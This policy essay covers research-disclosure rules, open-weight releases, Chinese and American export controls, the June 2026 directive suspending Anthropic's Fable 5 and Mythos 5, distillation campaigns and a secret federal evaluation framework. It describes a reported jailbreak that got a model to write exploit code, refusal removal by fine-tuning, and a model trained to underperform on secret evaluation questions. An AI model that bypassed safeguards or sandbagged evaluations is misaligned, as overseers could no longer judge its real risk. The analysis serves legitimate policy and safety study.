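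President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 told agencies to halt "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen dangerous new properties, and called for a new policy. Fourteen months later, the government released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which agencies were due to put into effect in mid-November 2026. The policy bars federal funding for the research outright, and a government board reviews proposals that might fall under the ban. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health called the policy the first explicit prohibition on such work. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that a working group will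 consider how to cover privately funded research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) adds that the government will monitor the use of AI in biology but has not banned funding for it.

The new policy replaces a fixed list of pathogens with a test based on the potential consequences of the research, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). The test covers new dangers that a list would miss, but it is harder to apply because scientists must predict the consequences of their work. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on a Chinese business site, a scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding and be ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years. The same report says 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis,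 which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice.

### What a reviewer should ask

A reviewer should consider whether somebody else could find the result independently. Two flu teams on different continents reached similar results within months of each other, which suggests that a third could have done the same. Cryptographers abroad soon stopped needing American papers. The reviewer should estimate how long a capable rival would take to find the result and delay publication no longer than that. The estimate should be based on the abilities of the people the reviewer fears, though, since a terrorist group might take much longer than a leading laboratory.

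The reviewer should then weigh how much the finding helps defenders against how much it helps attackers, which depends on who counts as a defender and who as an attacker. Encryption protects its users, but the NSA worried partly that it would hinder the agency's own eavesdropping. Wallerstein noted that excessive secrecy about cryptography could harm national security by leaving business data open to sabotage. With bird flu, defenders could gain by knowing which mutations to look for, but only if the altered virus resembled one that might arise naturally. Epstein's principle adapts well to AI, where a paper about a weakness that attackers are likely to exploit anyway has more defensive value than one that builds a new means of attack in order to study it.

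A reviewer can sometimes withhold details from most readers and share them with a few. This requires a list of eligible readers, someone to check them, and a lawful way to send them the material. The biosecurity board recommended redaction when none of these existed. An agency that wants to do this for AI papers has to set up all three before the first difficult paper arrives.

The reviewer has to understand the work but should not be the only party with a stake in the decision, which was the weakness of an NSA review without appeal. The reviewer also needs a deadline after which the authors may publish. Sixty days, the limit in Adleman's grant, is a reasonable starting point, because the flu review took about five months and the dispute spread worldwide in the meantime. NSF's refusal to accept unexplained objections is also worth copying, because it takes almost no effort and forces an agency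 to work out why it objects.

### Does publishing AI research help attackers?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a 2020 paper by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, examined a norm that AI researchers had borrowed from computer security, where people who find a flaw in a program usually tell the vendor first and publish later. This works in computer security because attackers may find the flaw anyway, and because the vendor can write a patch and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that these conditions often fail in AI. Publication helps attackers to the extent that they can use the knowledge and would not have had it otherwise. It helps defenders only if somebody can find a good fix and spread it. Software that imitates a voice or writes convincing propaganda exploits weaknesses in people and institutions, which nobody can fix quickly. They concluded that the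 AI field cannot assume disclosure favours defence, though this does not mean that it favours attack.

Their argument looks strongest for general capabilities and for models that people have already downloaded, since the developer cannot fix those copies. It is weaker for hosted models, which became common later, because a developer can change a hosted model for every user at once. In that respect some AI flaws are easier to fix than software flaws, since many computers run unpatched software for years.

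The framework faces other objections. Vendors fix flaws faster when they know that publication is coming. The framework also weighs only misuse against protection from misuse, and omits the benefit of letting other scientists check a published result. Its factors are hard to estimate. Members of the biosecurity board read the same manuscripts and still split 12 to 6. These objections do not refute the framework, but they suggest that officials should use it to choose the few papers to examine closely rather than to score every paper.

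### A paper about a weakness in deployed models

Suppose a university team discovers a way to bypass the safeguards on several companies' models. If the method is a small variation on tricks already circulating online, attackers will probably find it soon, and a long delay in publishing would mostly keep defenders ignorant. If finding it took months of computing or privileged access to a model, a delay would be more useful.

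For hosted models, the team should tell the developers first and give them a fixed period to respond. Afterwards it can publish the general cause of the weakness, the kinds of model affected, how it measured the effect and which defences worked. The exact inputs can stay with the developers and a few independent testers who need them to check the repairs. Selective disclosure is more practical here than it was for bird flu, because few people need the details and they are easy to identify. The developers should not control the publication date, since they would benefit from delay. A government body could hold the details and settle disagreements, but it should not have the power to stop publication.

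The decision is harder for downloadable models. Nobody can repair the copies already in use, so waiting for a fix achieves little, and publication warns the hospitals and firms that run them. The team could reasonably publish the warning at once and hold back the working inputs for longer. If the weakness gives access to something like help with a pathogen, the inputs should probably not be published at all.

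The authors should decide for themselves whether to hold something back, since a sponsor's demand could make the project lose its fundamental-research status. Even withholding by choice carries a legal risk, because details the team never intends to publish may fall outside both the published exemption and the fundamental-research exclusion. Sending them to a developer in Beijing could then require a licence, even though users everywhere would be safer if that developer fixed its model. BIS could remove the doubt by stating in advance that good-faith reports of a model's weaknesses to its developer need no licence.

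## Releasing or withholding model weights

A developer cannot recall weights it has published or control what others do with their copies. More than 200 companies and other organisations that strongly support open models concede this in Microsoft's July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and add that modified versions are hard to trace.

Anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of chosen examples. An official judging a release therefore learns little from how well the model refuses dangerous requests, and needs to know how dangerous it would be after someone had tried to make it so. OpenAI ran this kind of test on its gpt-oss models before publishing them in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI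 trained the models to score as high as possible on biology tasks, using a web browser, and on hacking puzzles. The altered models still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model. In biology they were perhaps slightly better than the open models already available, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. Other developers could copy the test. However, OpenAI ran it on its own models and had a commercial interest, and someone with better training methods in 2027 could make the same models more dangerous than the test showed.

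### Four policies

A government can leave the choice to the developer, as the United States has done for nearly every model so far. This policy needs no staff and avoids a constitutional fight, but the developer suffers only a small part of the harm if a release goes wrong.

A government can instead control private weights above some threshold and exempt published ones. The United States issued such a rule in January 2025 and withdrew it four months later.

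Developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to release models in stages. OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 in February 2019 and the largest version that November, and watched for misuse in between. Weights given only to approved people can easily leak. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Staging works better if the developer hosts the model for some months, sees how people abuse it, and then decides whether to publish the weights.

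Under licensing, a developer needs permission before releasing model weights. China proposed a light form of licensing in October 2026. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the Trump administration's unpublished review framework a de facto licensing system, but in August the White House was leaving American open-weight models out of its safety review.

### American policy on its own models

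President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked for a report on open weights, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, delivered in July 2024. NTIA assessed marginal risk, meaning the danger that publishing a model's weights adds beyond what closed models, other open models and ordinary tools such as search engines already make possible. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and advised the government to keep collecting evidence.

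NTIA's chapter on foreign rivals, *Geopolitical Considerations*, shows how hard the test is to apply. American open models were then stronger than most closed models from other countries, and Chinese laboratories had already reused the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama 2. A rival that downloads a model saves the chips and money it would have spent on training, so publication could weaken chip controls. The developer also cannot see who runs a downloaded model. OpenAI had caught state-backed hackers using ChatGPT because the model stayed on its servers, although NTIA noted that these hackers had chosen a closed model when open ones were available. The benefits NTIA listed included wider foreign use of American technology and better relations with countries that support open models, such as France and South Korea. It concluded that the extra risk to military and intelligence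 research was “unknown”.

The marginal-risk test has two problems that a new strategy should fix. First, its result depends on the release date. In 2024 an American release could be the strongest model anyone could download, but by late 2026 the best open models are Chinese, so an equally strong American release would add little risk. Second, the baseline rises with each release, so every model in a long series can pass by adding only slightly to the risk from the one before, even if the total increase over five years is large. Officials could address this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what a trained person can do without any model.

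Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first American attempt to control weights directly. Besides its better-known limits on chips, it required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Caixin Global (2025) reported that the rule covered weights developed anywhere with American chips, and that officials exempted open models because they judged the economic and social benefits greater than the threat. A company would have needed a licence to send its weights to a customer in a restricted country, but could have published the same weights for everyone without one. The exemption had some logic, since companies seldom give away models that took hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the main danger to private weights is theft or a secret sale. But the rule would not have stopped a rival from waiting for a model's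 weights to be published.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it, and did not replace the threshold. When officials wanted to restrict particular models in June 2026, they named the models in a directive to Anthropic.

### American policy on Chinese models

By then officials were also worried about models coming into the country. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four measures that they considered in 2025:

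- The Commerce Department could put several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could publish a warning about Chinese laboratories.
- The president could order that American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
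- The Commerce Department could use its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who wanted to keep regulation light stopped all four. Some of them later left the government, and in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as good as American ones and much cheaper. That revived the idea of a ban.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, argued that open-weight models are “inherently decelerationist” because they discourage investment in the strongest models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a reply to Ball, objects that the government's own complaints were about fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, neither of which depends on open weights. The effect Ball describes is plausible, since American companies have been moving to Chinese models to save money. But his argument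 is about revenue, so it applies equally to a successful American open model.

The administration then tried to separate the issue of open models from that of covert distillation. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, defended open models but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through covert distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that “sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table” for such conduct.

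The industry letter, dated 24 July, appeared that same week or soon after. Its signatories include Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI, Ball's employer, but not Anthropic. They asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no “premature restrictions” on open models. Many of them sell the chips, servers or services on which people run open models, which helps explain their support. Their best security argument is that defenders need models as strong as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses first.

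A ban on using Chinese models would mostly stop law-abiding American companies, because foreign users and criminals at home would still have the files. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would also be an odd tool, because the listing restricts what Americans send to Moonshot, and a company that already has the weights does not need to send anything. It could also add to existing doubts about whether reporting a flaw to a Chinese developer requires a license. Narrower measures, such as barring untested models from government systems and publishing test results, make more sense. A hidden backdoor in a bank's model is a real concern, but the bank can act on it if officials tell it what to look for.

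### China's draft of October 2026

The Chinese government has generally supported open releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the government benefits because these releases put Chinese technology into products around the world, attract investors and staff to start-ups, and challenge the high prices of American companies. They also suit developers that are short of chips, because users run the models on their own machines. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this support, since the state watches domestic networks closely and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to change the government's position.

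Signs of unease appeared before the autumn. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the second version of China's AI safety framework paid much more attention to the risks of open-source models. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, cited a July 2026 Reuters report that officials were considering limiting foreign access to advanced models, both open and closed.

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a notice proposing 40 additions to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Twenty-three are in AI. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the annex item by item, reports that a large model would be restricted if it met any one of these conditions:

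- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights);
- it ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Exporting a restricted technology requires a licence. Advanced agent systems would also be restricted, with limits such as 60 agents working at once or 200 tools. Exports of some AI technologies would be banned, including large models trained on what China calls its core data. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure among the banned technologies. Technology for generating malicious code with AI would be banned too, while AI tools that help find software flaws would only be restricted.

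A Chinese company could sell foreigners hosted access to a restricted model, through an app, website or programming interface, without a licence. It would need a licence to install the model on a foreign customer's own servers, and a company using its own overseas cloud could get approval automatically. The United States has done almost the reverse. It has never required a licence to publish weights, but in June 2026 it restricted hosted access to two models. Chan (2026) notes in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that the United States later lifted those restrictions.

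The draft excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, but the ministry does not read this as exempting a first release. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, the ministry's spokesperson listed open-sourcing among the technology exports that qualify for automatic licences, which are approved more or less as soon as the company declares the export. A first release of restricted weights would therefore count as an export and need a licence, even though the government intends to grant it. Under the American published exemption, by contrast, the release itself takes unclassified technology out of export control.

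An automatic licence gives the ministry advance notice of each important release and a procedure that it could later make slower or stricter. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes Beijing as “making clear that it can” shut off the outflow. Automatic licences apply to restricted technologies, so they would presumably not help a company whose model was classified as a banned technology. It is hard to say how a general model that writes malware very well would be classified, and the companies most likely to build one would want the final text to settle this.

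Exporters of any listed technology already have to register with the commerce ministry first, under a rule that took effect on 16 October and also covers exports begun before then. They must give details including the recipient, destination and intended use, which makes little sense for a file that anyone may download. A state-affiliated account reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had nonetheless registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of a new model at about the same time, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), so the draft controls had not stopped open releases.

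The public comment period closed on 15 November. By 28 October, the ministries had not issued an amended draft or a final catalogue, and registration continues until the final catalogue takes effect. A company or laboratory that depends on Chinese weights should check the ministry's site for a final text before relying on these thresholds.

### Applying the thresholds to 2026 models

Both governments set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, but the Chinese draft adds criteria for size and ranking. The table applies the American rule as if it were still in force and the Chinese draft as published in October.

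| Model | American rule of January 2025 | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot): 2.8 trillion parameters, weights published | Exempt, because published | Exempt, because already public; a new model of this size would need an automatic licence for open release |
| Qwen 3.8-Max (Alibaba): over 2 trillion parameters | Controlled only if the weights are private and training took more than 10^26 operations | Restricted by size unless the weights are already public; hosted access free |
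| Most Claude models of 2026 (Anthropic): hosted, under 10^26 operations by the company's own account | Not controlled | Not applicable to an American company; a Chinese equivalent would be caught only by size or ranking |

In "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier", which Anthropic published in December 2026, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The American threshold would therefore have missed at least some of the year's strongest models. Kaplan added that public estimates of these models' training computation have typically been too high, so an agency would need the developer's own records to enforce such a threshold.

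A very large model can also exceed the limit on parameters but stay under the limit on training operations, while a smaller model trained for longer can do the reverse. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter in use, for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. If a model with 2.8 trillion parameters trains on 30 trillion tokens and uses every parameter for each token, the total is 6 × 2.8 × 10^12 × 3 × 10^13, or about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the limit. But many large models use a mixture of experts, a design in which only a small share of the parameters work on any one token. If that share is one in 25, the total falls to about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the limit. These token counts and shares are illustrative, and Moonshot's real figures may differ.

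The Chinese ranking test is closer to what officials care about because it measures what a model can do. But a company could wait until newer models pushed its own out of the top ten and then export it. If American models held all ten places, the test would cover no Chinese model, however dangerous. A general ranking can also be a poor guide to a particular danger. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes found that Kimi K3, which is well over the Chinese size limit, had significantly weaker cyber abilities than other frontier models. RANE, however, describes Z.ai's GLM 5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. RANE's claim comes without a published test, so the institutes' result deserves more weight, but the two claims concern different models and both could be right.

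A sensible strategy would use the number of training operations or model size only to choose which models to test, because those numbers are available early. It would then decide what to do with each model based on tests for specific dangers, run after the kind of fine-tuning OpenAI tried on gpt-oss.

### The free-speech objection to licensing

China's government can stop a release, but an American government that required a licence to publish weights would have to defend the requirement in court against First Amendment free-speech claims. An article on the legal site Lawfare sides with the developer, arguing that large language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to count as "pure speech". If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling interest and a rule that restricts no more speech than necessary. A licence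 needed before publication would also be a prior restraint, which is why the encryption rules in *Bernstein* were struck down.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) replies that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives another reply based on the model's output, arguing that when a chatbot names the best Beatle, no human is communicating that opinion. It accepts that weights may still have some First Amendment protection.

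Rozenshtein's distinction seems right for most downloads, since most people download a model to use it. It is weaker for researchers who study weights to learn how models work and publish altered weights so that others can check their findings. A court might therefore protect some releases and not others, which would make a blanket licence risky. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights, though they still class limits on open release as a prior restraint. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight AI.

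The First Amendment objection is weaker against limits on Chinese models. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Americans may still have a right to receive what those organisations publish. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to people who asked for it. An American university that wanted to download Kimi K3 could try to rely on that case.

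*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building protections for speech into any licensing system anyway. This is good advice for a national strategy, because the protections would do little harm if courts later decided that weights are not speech. A developer could notify the government and share its test results. The three safeguards from *Bernstein* would then apply, and the government would have perhaps 30 days to go to court. If it did not, the developer could publish. The system would still need staff and technical judgement that the government may not have, and a determined developer could publish from another country.

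### What open weights do for safety research

Researchers with the weights can examine and change a model's internal activity as it runs, and see how its behaviour changes. Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, a study of how training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. In a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with the bad behaviour. Removing it eliminated most of that behaviour, even in versions that had learned it from different examples. An ordinary hosted service would not have let them see or alter that activity.

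Weights also let researchers test whether a safeguard survives an attack by someone who has a copy of the model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues trained models from scratch after removing text about dangerous biology from the training data. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. This largely failed, whereas a few dozen steps had been enough to defeat earlier safety methods. The experiment needed full control over both the training data and the finished model.

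Open weights also make results easier to check, because a downloaded model stays the same. Developers change or retire hosted models, and in June 2026 researchers working on Fable 5 lost it overnight when Anthropic switched it off. The signatories of the industry letter claim that openness may be among the most important routes to safety, since many people can find and fix weaknesses. Their evidence is limited to the history of open-source software, which is only partly comparable because nobody can repair the copies of a model already in use. Open models also trail the strongest closed ones by some months, and a finding about a 14-billion-parameter model may not hold for one a hundred times larger.

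American and British safety researchers depend partly on Chinese companies for this work. Soligo and colleagues, for example, studied Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. A broad American ban on Chinese models could stop American universities from using Qwen, and stricter Chinese licensing could make its successors unavailable to everyone.

*Deep Ignorance* also shows the risk. If a few dozen training steps can undo ordinary safety training, a published model's refusals barely hinder anyone with modest skill. Removing dangerous material before training holds up much better, but the filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it. Filtering suits narrow subjects such as virology, but it is less clear how a developer could filter out the ability to attack software, because the same skill makes a model useful for programming. Cost still keeps some attackers away,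 since the largest models need expensive hardware, though a criminal group can rent it. For most models published so far, the benefits to research probably outweigh this risk. The case for withholding is strongest for a model that is far better at finding software flaws than anything already available for download, at least until defenders have had a few months to repair their systems using a hosted version.

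## Controlling who may use a hosted model

When a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can turn customers away, watch for abuse and switch the model off. A government that wants to keep the model from a rival can therefore regulate who may log in. The United States first tried this in June 2026 and gave up after 18 days. The episode is the best evidence so far of the drawbacks of such a rule, although the government has published little about its side of the events.

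### The June 2026 directive

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It gave agencies 60 days to produce a classified test to identify the most advanced models. They also had to write a voluntary framework under which the government and selected partners could see these models up to 30 days before public release. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that the order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licences or prior approval. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributes that limit to the Trump adviser David Sacks, who feared that licensing would let the biggest laboratories capture their regulator.

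A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend software and networks.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

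An official told Axios that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. That company was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release but could not persuade it to do so. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes a sterner account from Sacks, who said that the jailbreak allowed the “operability of a cyber weapon” and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

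Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, disputed nearly all of this. The letter gave no details of the threat, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would stop all new releases, because no company can make a model that nobody can jailbreak. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute.

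Anthropic then tested the claim on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. These are the company's own tests and it had a great deal of money at stake, but Amazon and the government had the same report and could easily have checked. If the results are right, China already had the abilities this technique unlocked, so the directive did not keep them from China. Officials may have been more worried about the next jailbreak than about this one, which Anthropic's tests do not address. The company expects someone eventually to find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at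 once.

Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick freed certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter did not address exemptions for Fable 5. On 30 June Commerce lifted the remaining controls. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed to Lutnick's terms, which were to look for and deal with security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models.

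Anthropic's own list is more specific. The company promised to give designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though the filter blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did.

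Much of this resembles what the order of 2 June had invited companies to do voluntarily. The licence requirement therefore worked as a bargaining tool, whatever its effect on security. This sets a poor precedent for a voluntary scheme, because the next company invited will remember what happened to Anthropic.

### Distillation

The official reason for the June letter was cyberattacks. Hosted access also worries governments because a rival can distil the model. The rival sends the stronger model many questions covering the skills it wants, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. It never obtains the weights, but it skips much of the expensive trial and error by which the original learned to solve those problems. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, so the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

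In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that made more than 16 million exchanges with it. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average is under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. A limit on each account would therefore catch few of them, so the provider has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or thousands of users asking variations of one question.

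On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, took up the complaint in a memo to government agencies. He accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models, and said the government would share information about the campaigns with American companies. Sharing this information is sensible, because a laboratory that one company blocks can switch to another company's model.

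The figures and the memo do not show how much the Chinese models gained. A count of exchanges measures effort, and the companies that counted them would benefit from restrictions on their competitors. A government can justify helping companies close fraudulent accounts without a precise estimate, because the fraud is already a breach of contract, but it would need much better evidence to justify cutting off honest foreign customers.

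### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department can require a licence for an export, a re-export or a transfer. It had never before treated the use of an AI model as any of these, and several lawyers doubted that it could.

Giving a model's weights to a foreign engineer is probably a release of technology, and so a deemed export if it happens inside the United States. Ordinary customers, however, never receive the weights; they send text to a server and get text back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of the model is "a considerable stretch". BIS explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology does not reveal it.

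BIS had also addressed cloud software in general. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. An agency may change its mind, but a private letter to one company is a bad way to do it, because every other provider of online software is left unsure which rule applies. Congress seems to have read the law as BIS used to. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it, though legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

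Lutnick's letter cited two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

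The first provision covers new technologies but leaves open what counts as exporting one. The second fits the stated danger quite well, because Chinese or Russian intelligence agencies would want a tool that finds software flaws, but it does not obviously support a ban on Canadians and Japanese. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* notes that Commerce often sends private letters of this kind to chip exporters, usually about specific buyers linked to weapons programmes, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

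The government's best reply would probably rely on distillation. If a customer can extract a model's abilities by questioning it, access might amount to handing over the technology. The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which people mostly cannot. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States the source code can be a deemed export, while giving the same person the object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it. So for software, the possibility of laborious extraction is not enough to make access a deemed export. This comparison covers only people inside the country, but a simpler objection applies everywhere. Distillation takes a very large number of exchanges and an intention to train a model, so it might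 justify requiring a licence for bulk use by a suspect laboratory, but it gives no reason to require one for a Canadian who asks one question.

Rozenshtein suggests another route, which is to treat the model's answers as controlled technology. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer containing, for example, working attack code might fit that definition. Each answer clearly reaches the user, so there is no doubt that it was released. Just Security makes a similar point about weapons, since a foreign user might get a model to write guidance code for a missile without accessing its weights. This theory seems sound, but it would justify controlling only dangerous answers. A ban on all foreign use would also require finding that the developer's filters do not work, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

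Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had staff in Canada, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It argued that the directive exceeded the export-control statute, and that a model and its answers are informational materials, which sanctions law protects. The company dropped the case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, after access returned and before the court ruled, so the legal question is as open as it was on 12 June. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers, who said that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". In November BIS dealt with rented chips by requiring licences for the hardware, which avoided deciding whether remote use is an export. That approach is not available for a hosted model, because the model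 never leaves the developer's building.

If the strategy calls for this power, the government should ask Congress for it. The statute could define which kinds of remote use count as exports and include the three safeguards from *Bernstein*. This would slow officials somewhat, but they could still issue short emergency orders that expire unless a court extends them.

### The August framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework, and the next day it showed the details to more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The framework asks developers to let the government examine an advanced model for up to 30 days before release. It applies only to closed models whose cyber abilities pass a certain threshold. The Treasury and the departments of War and Homeland Security led the design of that threshold.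 According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the tests and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished.

Outsiders have had trouble getting the framework. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria before the August meeting. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents, Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government quickly handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The government had also reached an agreement with the group that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House cyber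 office then declined to produce key documents.

There are decent reasons to keep part of the scheme secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do badly on them and stay under the threshold, or to refuse only those questions. A published list of the attacks that worry officials most would also give foreign services some idea of where American networks are weak. In August the companies were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so the text may not have been final.

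These reasons justify keeping the questions secret, and perhaps the threshold, but not the procedure, which includes who examines the model, what happens if it does badly, how the government protects the developer's secrets, and whom the developer can appeal to. An enemy would learn almost nothing useful from the procedure, but a small company would learn whether it can afford to build a model that might qualify. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read the rules are large, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the text published.

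Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the scheme is voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the Chinese reporter that it is a kind of soft compliance system, in which companies cannot refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. Events in June support her view. Late that month, OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved the users one by one. The claim that the scheme is voluntary would be more credible if the published text showed what a developer may refuse.

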